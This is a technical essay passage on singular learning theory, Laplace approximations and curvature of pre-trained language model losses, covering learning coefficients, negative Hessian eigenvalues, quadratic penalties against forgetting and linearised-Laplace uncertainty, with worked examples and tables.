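*Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) sets out a rule for cases where the loss is the square of a single product of powers of the weights. The coefficient is 1 divided by twice the largest power, and the multiplicity is the number of weights with that power. For $ab$, both weights have power 1, so the coefficient is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

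The local learning coefficient applies the same definition to a neighbourhood of one minimum. In the example with a true product of 1, the coefficient is 1/2 with multiplicity 1 everywhere on the valley, including $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalue but not this coefficient.

### Watanabe's formula and Laplace's

The marginal likelihood depends on how much prior volume fits the data, so the learning coefficient appears in its large-data formula. With $L_N$ for the average loss on $N$ observations and $\theta_0$ for the best weights,

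$$-\log p(A)=N L_N(\theta_0)+\lambda\log N-(m-1)\log\log N+O_p(1),$$

where the last term stays bounded in probability. The Laplace approximation gives

$$-\log p(A)\approx N L_N(\theta^*)-\log p(\theta^*)-\tfrac D2\log 2\pi+\tfrac12\log\det H .$$

If all $D$ eigenvalues of $H$ grow in proportion to $N$, the determinant term grows like $\tfrac D2\log N$, and the two formulas agree. A zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the estimated marginal likelihood infinite. Adding weight decay keeps the estimate finite, but then the formula counts only the directions with non-zero curvature. This gives the right answer on the smooth valley, where one direction is curved and $\lambda$ is 1/2, but the wrong answer at the crossing.

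If the true product is 0, each weight has a standard Gaussian prior, and we ignore sampling noise, the integral has a closed form. The table shows how far the log marginal likelihood falls below the log-likelihood of the best weights.

| Observations | Exact | Watanabe's terms, without the constant | Regular formula, $\tfrac D2\log N$ | Laplace at the origin, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
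| 10,000 | 3.15 | 2.38 | 9.21 | 0 |
| 100 million | 7.14 | 6.30 | 18.42 | 0 |

Watanabe's terms stay within one unit of the exact value. The regular formula gives far too large a penalty for the two weights. Laplace with weight decay gives no penalty, because its estimate of the posterior is identical to the prior.

The theorem requires a smooth (analytic) model that can represent the true distribution exactly, which no language model can. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) give a local version whose first term uses the loss at a particular minimum. If two minima have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient by a factor of roughly $N$ raised to the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 observations, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 10,000 to one.

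So a checkpoint may lie outside the region that holds most of the posterior probability, even if no other weights have a lower loss. Levine treats it as an open question whether gradient descent tends to find the solutions that are most probable under the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that late in training, gradient descent samples from a local posterior adjusted for the regions that the optimiser can reach. Earlier derivations of a link between gradient descent and the posterior assumed that the loss is quadratic near its minima.

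### Sampling near the checkpoint

Computing a learning coefficient exactly is infeasible for almost all networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They start at the checkpoint $\theta^*$ and draw weights from

$$q(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-N\beta L_N(\theta)-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log N}.$$

The factor $\beta$ weakens the data, and $\tau$ keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. The estimate is the average rise in loss, suitably scaled:

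$$\hat\lambda=N\beta\,\big(\mathbb E_q[L_N(\theta)]-L_N(\theta^*)\big).$$

At the crossing in $y=abx$, with $\tau=1$ and perfect sampling, this gives 0.38 for 10,000 observations and 0.44 for 100 million. The value approaches 1/2 slowly because of the extra logarithm. For an ordinary bowl with two weights, the value is almost exactly 1.

Sampling in millions of dimensions is rarely perfect. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches with Gaussian noise added at each step. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD and four related methods on deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no activation functions. Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients for these networks, so the researchers could check each estimate against the exact value.

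The larger tests used networks with up to about 100 million weights, mostly at highly degenerate minima. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, in the style of the optimisers RMSProp and Adam, gave accurate estimates of the coefficient over the widest range of step sizes. In the networks with about 10 million weights, plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. In a smaller test with up to about 10,000 weights, which included less degenerate minima, the two adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the coefficient, and two momentum-based samplers did best overall.

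Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran the RMSProp version on a four-layer language model and got consistent estimates over training, but there is no exact answer to compare them with. Theory doesn't explain the successes either, because the standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow, and deep linear networks with two or more layers violate it. These networks are also a relatively mild test because their learning coefficient always equals half the number of directions that lead away from the set of best weights. In general the coefficient can be lower than that. For example, the loss $w^4$ has one such direction and a coefficient of 1/4.

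Weights sampled near a trained model can be informative without a Gaussian approximation to the loss. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) sampled weights around a trained image classifier and recorded which images' losses rose and fell together. The images grouped largely according to the dictionary hierarchy behind their labels, with dogs near other mammals and far from vehicles.

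Samples still depend on the prior, though. In a flat direction, the researcher's choice of $\tau$ largely determines how far the samples spread. Fine-tuning also requires a density, and fitting one to samples is the step that failed for Kessler and colleagues.

### Rescaling a network changes its Gaussian

Someone could rescale a trained network before publishing it without changing its predictions. In $y=abx$, this could move the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$. The curvature changes to compensate, as it did for the log-odds, so with $N$ observations, raising $a$ by one per cent adds $0.00005N$ to the curvature penalty at either setting. This also holds for a diagonal penalty such as EWC's, because rescaling acts on each weight separately. But an isotropic penalty for the same one per cent increase is a hundred times larger at the second setting.

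Weight decay is isotropic too, so a Laplace approximation that includes it depends on the scaling. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, study empirical Bayes, the common procedure of choosing the prior's precision by maximising the Laplace marginal likelihood. They derive the chosen precision exactly for this two-weight model. With 10,000 observations, it is 0.50 at $(1,1)$ and 0.01 at $(10,\,0.1)$, so the standard deviation along the valley rises from 1.4 to 10.

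Their remedy rescales every network to a standard form before fitting the Gaussian. For each hidden unit, the algorithm adjusts the balance between the sizes of the incoming and outgoing weights. This balance is determined by a setting between 0 and 1, which is also chosen using the marginal likelihood. Two networks that differ only by rescaling then get the same marginal likelihood, the same prior precision and the same error bars from linearised Laplace.

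In the main experiment, Pal and Rai trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and made 20 randomly rescaled copies with practically identical outputs. Across the copies, the standard method produced prior precisions that differed by a factor of up to 4.1, log marginal likelihoods that spanned 34,700 units, and predicted probabilities for a class that differed by up to 0.26. With the standard form, these probabilities differed by about one in a million.

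The standard method also failed at model comparison. Of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, it ranked the one with 64 units per layer above the one with 128. Strongly rescaling only the narrower network reversed this ranking in all 400 comparisons.

Random rescaling changes the chosen precision much more than normal training does. When Pal and Rai retrained the network from scratch, the logarithm of the chosen precision had a standard deviation of 0.016, compared with 0.356 under rescaling. Ordinary weight decay already pulls networks towards a balanced form, but a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 still benefited from the remedy without any random rescaling. Its average test loss fell from 0.877 to 0.734, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.248 to 0.130. Accuracy stayed at about 77 per cent. Three larger networks with normalisation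 layers, where the method applied only to the last layer, were already close to the standard form and did not benefit.

The algorithm requires ReLU-like activations and no normalisation layers between the units it rescales, so it doesn't carry over directly to a whole transformer.

### Following the valley

Roy and colleagues address all continuous redundancies at once by treating weight settings as the same point if a continuous path connects them without changing any prediction on the training data. The result is called a quotient space. The Gauss-Newton matrix measures local distance in this space, since it assigns zero length to any small step that leaves those predictions unchanged.

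The sampler takes many short random steps and recomputes the matrix after each one. It moves only in directions that change the predictions, so it doesn't require a width along the valley. A single step is closely related to linearised Laplace, which replaces the network with its linear approximation around the checkpoint. For $y=abx$, the linearised model gives a product of 1 at $(1.71,\,0.29)$, where the real product is 0.5.

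The experiments used a network with 44,000 weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and one with 270,000 for CIFAR-10. All three methods had the same prior precision.

| Accuracy (%) | Many short steps | Linearised Laplace | Gaussian samples in the real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7 | 92.6 | 14.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6 | 86.2 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 86.3 | 71.7 |

Gaussian samples did no better than guessing on Fashion-MNIST. They did less badly on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues used a much narrower prior there, which they needed to get meaningful samples. Accuracy is the safest column to compare. The paper reports an average loss of 0.001 for the short-step method on Fashion-MNIST, which is impossible at 90.6 per cent accuracy because each wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69.

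It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. The theory focuses on networks with more weights than observations, where the Gauss-Newton matrix must have zero eigenvalues. Instella-MoE has 444 pre-training tokens per weight, so any zero eigenvalues would have to come from symmetries and unused parts. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the method also becomes questionable with a diagonal or block-diagonal matrix. In $y=abx$, dropping the interaction between $a$ and $b$ leaves a matrix with no zero eigenvalue, which wrongly assigns a nonzero length to steps along the valley.

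Removing symmetries isn't always enough, as factor analysis shows. This model explains a set of observed variables by a few hidden factors plus noise. With 10 variables and three factors, it has 40 parameters. Three dimensions are redundant because rotating the factors doesn't change the predictions, so the regular coefficient is half of the remaining 37, or 18.5. Drton and colleagues prove that this is correct for typical data with three factors. If the data contain only one factor, the coefficient drops to 14.5, and the rotations can't explain this further drop. A network that is larger than its task requires may also have a lower coefficient than its symmetries can explain.

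### Which uses survive

How far fine-tuning moves the weights matters most for the quadratic penalty. The table uses the valley again, starting at $(1,1)$ with 10,000 observations and a penalty made from the full Hessian.

| Change in $(a,b)$ | True rise in total loss | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | 52.5 | 50 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 0.03 | 0 |
| (0.30, −0.30) | 40.5 | 0 |
| (0.30, −0.23), along the valley | 0 | 24 |

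The penalty is accurate for the two short moves, but for the longer ones it misses a harmful change and penalizes a harmless one. Leaving flat directions unpenalized is therefore safe only for moves short enough that the valley of equally good weights stays nearly straight. With 7.1 trillion observations, moving the weights in opposite directions by only 0.0007 adds one unit of total loss that the penalty misses, although one unit spread over so many tokens makes no noticeable difference to the model.

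Predicting from the centre is still fully justified, since every point in the valley gives the same predictions. But we can't call the centre the best estimate of the weights, because the settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are equally good. With a symmetric prior, the posterior mean is $(0,0)$, which predicts zero for every input.

Error bars on predictions remain meaningful for some inputs. On inputs like the training data, moving along the valley doesn't change the predictions under linearised Laplace, so the Gaussian's arbitrary width in that direction doesn't affect the error bars. But a new input may activate a unit that was inactive throughout pre-training. The predictions then depend on weights that the data never constrained, and the error bar reflects the chosen prior.

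Flat directions cause the most trouble when comparing models by their Laplace marginal likelihood, because they directly affect its value. A standard form prevents rescaling from changing the ranking, but Pal and Rai point out that it does not correct the coefficient of $\log N$.

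## Is a pre-trained language model at the bottom of a quadratic bowl?

A pre-trained language model is not exactly at the bottom of a quadratic bowl, although a checkpoint from the end of training can be close enough for a short fine-tuning run. The Laplace penalty makes three assumptions about the pre-training loss at the checkpoint: its gradient is zero, it doesn't curve downwards in any direction, and it stays close to quadratic as far as fine-tuning moves the weights. Any of these can fail while the others hold. The loss could be quadratic with the checkpoint partway up the side of the bowl. The checkpoint could be at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Or it could be at a minimum where the loss is quadratic only within a tiny distance. Most direct measurements of these properties come from models with fewer than a billion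 weights, so they are only indirect evidence about a model the size of Instella-MoE.

### What a leftover gradient does

Let $g$ and $H$ now be the gradient and Hessian of the average pre-training loss per token at the checkpoint $\theta^*$. If $H$ has only positive eigenvalues, completing the square gives, for a movement $\delta$,

$$L(\theta^*)+g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta \;=\; L(\theta^*)-\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g+\tfrac12(\delta+H^{-1}g)^\top H\,(\delta+H^{-1}g).$$

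The bowl has the same curvature as before, but its lowest point is at $\theta^*-H^{-1}g$. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with curvature $h_i$ and slope $g_i$, the centre moves by $-g_i/h_i$, and the checkpoint's loss is $g_i^2/(2h_i)$ above the minimum.

Suppose the slope is 0.0001 in two directions, but the curvature is 1 in the stiff direction and 0.0001 in the flat one. The centre moves by 0.0001 in the stiff direction and by 1 in the flat one, which is a long way for a typical network weight. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by 0.1 in the flat direction, a penalty without the gradient adds 0.0000005 per token whichever way they move. With the gradient included, the quadratic rises by 0.0000105 one way, 21 times as much, and falls by 0.0000095 the other. In general, the missing linear term is larger than the quadratic one for any move shorter than $2g_i/h_i$, so a leftover gradient matters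 most for short moves in flat directions.

These small amounts add up over the number of training tokens, $N$. If the checkpoint's average loss per token is $\epsilon$ above the bottom of the bowl, the checkpoint is $\sqrt{2N\epsilon}$ standard deviations from the Gaussian's correct centre. For Instella-MoE's 7.1 trillion tokens, a gap of one millionth gives a distance of about 3,800 standard deviations. A gap of 0.001 gives about 119,000, nearly as far as a typical sample from the Gaussian. Neither gap would noticeably affect the model's predictions on pre-training text.

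Moving the centre by $-H^{-1}g$ would fix this in theory, but $g$ is very hard to estimate accurately enough. If the gradients of individual tokens are independent and have covariance $H$, as they would in a correct model, the noise in their average over $n$ sampled tokens has covariance $H/n$. That noise alone makes the checkpoint appear to be $D/2n$ above the minimum. For 16 billion weights and ten million tokens, the apparent gap is 800 per token, while the loss itself is about 2 or 3. Reducing the gap to 0.001 would take 8 trillion tokens, more than the pre-training set contains.

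### Why pre-training stops short of a mode

Developers usually choose the number of training tokens in advance and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, on a schedule of that length. Training ends when the tokens run out, whether or not the gradient has reached zero. Each step also uses the gradient of only one batch, so the weights keep fluctuating around any minimum by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

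The gradient doesn't always shrink much during training. In GPT-2 experiments from *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the norm of the full-data gradient hardly decreased while the loss kept improving, though it did decrease for BERT. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), Defazio trained a model with 120 million weights on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient norm rose during the second half of training. Correcting the optimiser removed most of the rise.

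The gradient norm can rise without the model moving away from a minimum. If a normalisation layer cancels the scale of some weights, halving those weights leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles the gradient with respect to the weights. The curvature quadruples, so $\tfrac12g^\top H^{-1}g$ stays the same. This quantity better measures how far the checkpoint is from the bottom, but it is much harder to compute.

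The usual optimiser, AdamW, adds another complication. It is a version of Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is the running average of that weight's squared gradient. If weight decay enters through the loss, Adam divides the decay term too. AdamW applies the decay separately, at the same rate for every weight. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) and proved that the two procedures are not equivalent.

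With decay coefficient $\rho$, and ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, AdamW's average update is zero when

$$\nabla L(\theta)=-\rho\,\sqrt v\;\theta .$$

An L2 penalty would give $-\rho\theta$ on the right, which is the gradient of a fixed Gaussian log prior. AdamW's term also contains $\sqrt v$, which depends on the data, the current weights and the batch size. If a weight has an average Fisher information of one millionth per token, 7.1 trillion tokens give it a precision of 7.1 million. With batches of four million tokens, $\sqrt v$ is about $5\times10^{-7}$, and a decay coefficient of 0.1 acts like a prior with a precision of 355,000. Batches four times larger would halve the precision of this apparent prior, but a real prior can't depend on the batch size.

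*Adam-family Methods with Decoupled Weight Decay in Deep Learning* (2023) describes AdamW as having no clear objective function. However, *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that AdamW can settle at the same points as training on an L2-regularised loss if the decay coefficient times each weight is much less than 1. But the derivation uses exact gradients, so $\sqrt v$ shrinks almost to zero, which batch noise prevents in real training.

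Even if AdamW converged, the gradient of the cross-entropy would not be zero, and the checkpoint would not be the MAP estimate under any prior that could be specified before training.

### Negative curvature throughout pre-training

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs of GPT-style models with between 43 million and 787 million weights. It found negative curvature throughout pre-training in every set of runs. After the warm-up at the start of training, the negative curvature was usually less than a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature.

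This is enough to make a quadratic model of training fail. Along a direction with curvature $-c$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the quadratic's stationary point by $1+\eta c$ at every step. Suppose the negative curvature is a tenth the size of the largest positive curvature, and the learning rate times the largest positive curvature is 2, the stability limit for plain gradient descent. Each step then multiplies the distance by 1.2, and a hundred steps multiply it by 83 million. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same growth takes about 920 steps. The real training runs stayed stable because the curvature of a real loss changes as the weights move.

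The most negative eigenvalue of one batch's Hessian is, on average, lower than that of the full Hessian, because each batch has accidental negative curvature in its own directions. Cai and colleagues found that these directions were nearly orthogonal from one batch to the next. Granziol saw a related effect in Pythia 12B, where the negative eigenvalues disappeared on a larger sample of the training data. The same bias may partly explain the negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model.

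Cai and colleagues reduced the bias by drawing a fresh batch at every step. Each step multiplied a vector by the Hessian plus an adjustable amount of positive curvature, then subtracted a small multiple of the result from the vector. They searched for the smallest added curvature that kept the vector from growing without limit. This search always returns a negative estimate of the lowest eigenvalue, even for a loss with no negative curvature, so the sign of a very small estimate would mean little. Simulations of training on the uncorrected quadratic are better evidence for the sign, because they diverged whatever the learning rate.

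These measurements are for a Hessian rescaled the way Adam rescales gradients, with weight decay added. Rescaling can change the size of a negative eigenvalue but can't remove it, and adding weight decay only raises the eigenvalues. The ordinary Hessian, which the Laplace approximation uses, must therefore have negative eigenvalues too. But the "under a tenth" ratio doesn't carry over to it.

If the fine-tuning penalty has a negative eigenvalue, it decreases as the weights move away from the checkpoint along the corresponding eigenvector. Because pre-training uses so many more tokens than fine-tuning, even very slight negative curvature could outweigh the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and leave the combined quadratic without a minimum.

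Cai and colleagues then added just enough curvature to cancel the negative part and simulated training again. In one run they show, training on the corrected quadratic was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times. Many checkpoints were similarly close to becoming unstable, a state called the edge of stability. A large enough drop in the learning rate moved training away from this edge for the rest of the run, but negative curvature remained common under all the learning-rate schedules.

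### A quadratic that follows real training

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained a transformer with 150 million non-embedding weights on 3 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they trained for another tenth of the run's length, replacing the real loss with an approximation fitted at that checkpoint. They kept the data, learning-rate schedule and optimiser state the same.

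One approximation replaced the network with its linearisation but kept the cross-entropy loss. The other was fully quadratic, with the Gauss-Newton matrix as its curvature. The table gives the percentage of the whole token budget over which training on the approximation reproduced the real fall in loss to within 10 per cent. Each test covered 10 per cent of the budget, so the maximum is 10. The batch size is the number of 1,024-token sequences in each step.

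| Starting checkpoint | Batch size 1, linearised | Batch size 1, quadratic | Batch size 64, linearised | Batch size 64, quadratic | Batch size 1,024, linearised | Batch size 1,024, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20% of training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30% of training | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 40% of training | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
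| 50% of training | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 60% of training | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 70% of training | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| 80% of training | 9.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 90% of training | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| End of training | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The quadratic approximation made halfway through training was useful for at most 1.9 per cent of the training budget. The one made at the 90 per cent checkpoint was useful for at least 8.4 per cent, or about 250 million tokens. The bottom rows are the relevant ones because fine-tuning usually starts from a late checkpoint. In the runs behind those rows, the learning rate had fallen to a small fraction of its peak. With a constant learning rate, the approximation followed the real run very poorly.

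The test is encouraging for a Gaussian prior, but it differs from fine-tuning with a Laplace penalty. The training text came from the same source throughout, whereas fine-tuning data can push the weights in directions that pre-training rarely took. The quadratic also included the gradient at the checkpoint, which the Laplace penalty leaves out. Meterez and colleagues evaluated the resulting weights on the real loss, so they showed that the approximation led training to good weights, but not that it predicts how much the loss rises, which a penalty has to do.

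### How dropping the negative part reconciles the two studies

Cai and colleagues kept the whole Hessian, whose negative eigenvalues make the quadratic fall without limit, while Meterez and colleagues kept only the Gauss-Newton part, which has no negative eigenvalues. In the earlier network with two weights, keeping only the Gauss-Newton part replaced a curvature of −0.5 with 0. Cai and colleagues also made their quadratic usable by adding enough curvature to cancel the negative part. So a developer can have a valid Gaussian and a reasonable local model of training if the precision comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix or the Fisher information.

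The real loss still has the negative curvature that the Gauss-Newton approximation drops. Along a direction of negative curvature, the loss bends downwards until higher-order terms stop the fall. The Gauss-Newton quadratic is flat or rising along that direction, so its penalty for short moves is too high.

The studies disagree about how large the negative part is. Meterez and colleagues also computed the Adam-rescaled Hessian, and found negative eigenvalues as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64 and significantly larger at 1,024. The corresponding directions lay almost entirely in the input weight matrices of the feed-forward layers. The researchers suspect that neurons that rarely activate are the cause. Such a neuron's gradients are nearly always zero, so Adam divides its curvature by a number close to zero, which makes even a small curvature very large.

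If that is right, these outliers reflect Adam's scaling more than the ordinary Hessian. Cai and colleagues may have avoided some of them by excluding text with rare tokens, which cause a similar distortion. Their search also started from the optimiser's momentum (its running average of gradients), so it could miss a direction that barely overlaps with that average. But the two teams used different architectures and training settings, and neither ran both methods on the same checkpoint.

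Without Adam's scaling, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian agreed well on their largest eigenvalues but differed more in the flat directions. When each matrix's eigenvalues were sorted from largest to smallest, a direction ten times further down the list had about a ninth of the curvature in the Gauss-Newton matrix, but between a fifth and a quarter in the Hessian. A prior based on the Gauss-Newton matrix should therefore be most reliable in the high-curvature directions, where it does most to limit forgetting.

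Meterez and colleagues also measured how the gradient was distributed across directions at the end of training, using Adam's scaling. For the Gauss-Newton matrix, the loss gap $g_i^2/2h_i$ declined only as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$, where $i$ is the direction's position in the list. If the middle of that range applied throughout, the stiffest tenth of the directions would hold only about 14 per cent of the total gap. Together with the decline in curvature, these figures imply that the centre shifts about six times as far in direction ten million as in direction 100,000. Sampling noise could explain part of this even spread. When a gradient is estimated from a sample of tokens, the variance of its noise is proportional to the curvature, which would make the apparent gap the same in every direction.

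### How far can fine-tuning move?

The most direct test comes from Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pre-trained models with 60 million weights on between 12 billion and 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on up to ten million tokens of computer code from a dataset called StarCoder. For each run, they took the actual change in the weights, $\Delta$, and compared the real pre-training loss afterwards with the prediction

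$$L(\theta^*)+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta .$$

The prediction was close for small fine-tuning learning rates and usually too high for larger ones. It was also close for the models with the least pre-training and got worse as the token budget grew. The budget of 48 billion tokens, or 800 tokens per weight, is the closest to Olmo 3 7B's 847, while the largest budget is 3,200 per weight. Even if the ratio of tokens to weights is what matters, the results may not carry over unchanged to a model a hundred times larger.

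One likely reason for the overestimate is that cross-entropy eventually rises in a straight line as the logits get worse, while a parabola keeps getting steeper. In the yes-or-no model that predicts yes with probability 0.8, raising the weight by 10 increases the average loss by 1.78, and lowering it by 10 increases it by 6.39. The quadratic approximation gives an increase of 8 in both cases.

Another possible reason is the missing gradient term. Watts and colleagues left it out because long pre-training should make the gradient small, but they did not report its size. If the pre-training loss initially sloped slightly downhill in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, it would increase less than predicted. The comparison can't separate this effect from the effect of the loss not being exactly quadratic.

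An overestimate would be a fairly safe error for a penalty, since it would protect old knowledge more than necessary. But these fine-tuning runs had no penalty, and the quadratic could overestimate the damage from ordinary fine-tuning while underestimating it for runs that use the quadratic as a penalty. An optimiser minimising a loss that includes the quadratic favours directions where the quadratic predicts little damage, including those where the prediction is wrong. The curved valley of the earlier two-weight network had such a direction, where the penalty did nothing to discourage a harmful move.

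Watts and colleagues mainly wanted to make the bowl flatter before fine-tuning starts. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They compared 60-million-weight models pre-trained on 192 billion tokens at the same fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after ordinary AdamW pre-training and by about 0.1 after SAM. SAM also reduced the curvature along the fine-tuning direction, and the quadratic predicted forgetting more accurately for the SAM models.

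Raising the peak learning rate during pre-training or shortening the final learning-rate decay had similar effects, although either could make the base model slightly worse. So two checkpoints with almost the same pre-training loss can differ greatly in how much fine-tuning damages them. This supports including curvature in the prior, because the difference can't be seen from the weights and the loss alone.

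The largest experiment took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it with SAM on another 50 billion. Before fine-tuning, its average benchmark score was 42.9, compared with 43.2 for a model given the same training without SAM. The SAM model lost 31 per cent less benchmark performance than the other model after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent less on another and 35 per cent less on instruction following, but no less on a music dataset. Watts and colleagues tested the quadratic prediction only on the 60-million-weight models, so the larger experiment is better evidence that flatness helps than that the quadratic is accurate.

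### The optimiser chooses the direction

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, also drop the gradient, reasoning that pre-training should end near a local minimum. They then simplify the Hessian until the forgetting caused by a change $\Delta W$ in one layer is roughly proportional to

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input on pre-training text. According to this formula, a large change does little damage if it hardly affects the layer's output on that text. The simplification treats layers as independent, which fits poorly with the strong interactions that Granziol and Juarev measured between layers.

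Liu and colleagues pre-trained GPT-2 small with either AdamW or Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. They then fine-tuned both models on mathematics, instructions and code, with a range of learning rates. Using the same optimiser for both stages gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning. Models fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics gave a similar result, and AdamW did better than the other optimisers and low-rank adapters.

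The results fit a bowl with very unequal curvature, in which the direction of movement matters as much as the distance. They don't show that the gradient is zero, because a small non-zero gradient could easily leave the ranking of optimisers unchanged. Adam takes smaller steps, relative to the gradient, for weights with large gradients, and pre-training probably determined some of these weights precisely. Ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW may therefore already provide some of the protection that an explicit Fisher penalty would add.

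### Long runs and individual facts

The length of fine-tuning also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules, but they could still interpret such text for orders of magnitude more steps. Much later, the internal representations that supported this ability began to deteriorate as noise in the updates accumulated.

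Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time before the change in behaviour and quadrupled the time before the loss of representations. Pulling the weights towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the later loss, while weight decay made it happen sooner. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation between the two changes in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. During the early period, a linear approximation to the network is plausible because its features have hardly changed. After a long drift, curvature measured at the original checkpoint may no longer describe the model, although a penalty can still help by preventing the drift.

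A local approximation can be accurate on average but a poor guide to whether the model will forget a particular fact. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tracks the gap in log probability between a correct answer and its strongest competitor. For six checkpoints with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, a linear approximation predicted how small weight changes would affect these gaps, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. Yet five predictions of forgetting based on the same approximation failed on new data. The approximation broke down only for facts whose sensitivity to the weights could change a lot during fine-tuning, and the checkpoints still retained most of those facts.

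## Can samples from the Gaussian be trusted as a measure of uncertainty?

Samples from the Gaussian measure uncertainty poorly when used as weights in the real network, and much better when used in its linear approximation. Even then, the size of the error bars depends on the prior's precision, which is easy to set badly.

Fine-tuning with a quadratic penalty draws no samples from the Gaussian, and the weights usually stay near its centre. Averaging predictions over samples relies on weights drawn from the whole Gaussian, and in high dimension most of these are far from the centre. A penalty that is accurate near the centre therefore doesn't guarantee useful samples.

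### Why sampled weights underfit

The two-weight network $y=abx$ shows how this goes wrong. With its centre at $(1,1)$, 10,000 observations and a weight-decay prior with a precision of 1, the Gaussian had a standard deviation of 1 along the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. A sample that lies $z$ standard deviations along that direction has the product

$$ab=\Big(1+\frac{z}{\sqrt2}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{z}{\sqrt2}\Big)=1-\frac{z^2}{2}.$$

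The average of $z^2$ is 1, so the average product is 0.5, and the averaged prediction is half of what it should be for every input. According to the quadratic, sampling should raise the summed loss on the data by 0.5 on average, but it actually raises it by 3,750. More data makes this worse, because the width along the valley stays at 1 while each new observation adds to the summed loss.

A large network has many such directions, which is why Gaussian samples did no better than guessing in one of Roy and colleagues' experiments. A narrower prior hides the problem. With a precision of 100, the average product in this example would be 0.995. But the error bars would then reflect how much disturbance the network can tolerate rather than what anyone believed about the weights.

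*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) compares the Gaussian with the true posterior on a problem small enough for long-run sampling. The model has two weights, $w$ and $b$, and uses the output $5\tanh(wx+b)$ to classify points on a line as left or right of zero. The true posterior, estimated from 100,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, is skewed. The Gaussian has the same peak but is symmetric, so it extends into a region where the true posterior has almost no mass. Some samples from that region give extremely wrong predictions, which distort the average prediction.

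### Predicting with the linearised network

Because the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Hessian of the linearised network, Immer and colleagues argue that a Gaussian built from it is really an approximate posterior for that network, and that predictions should come from there too:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $J(x)$ contains the gradients of the outputs at the trained weights. This is linearised Laplace. The outputs are linear in the weights, so a Gaussian over the weights gives a Gaussian over the outputs:

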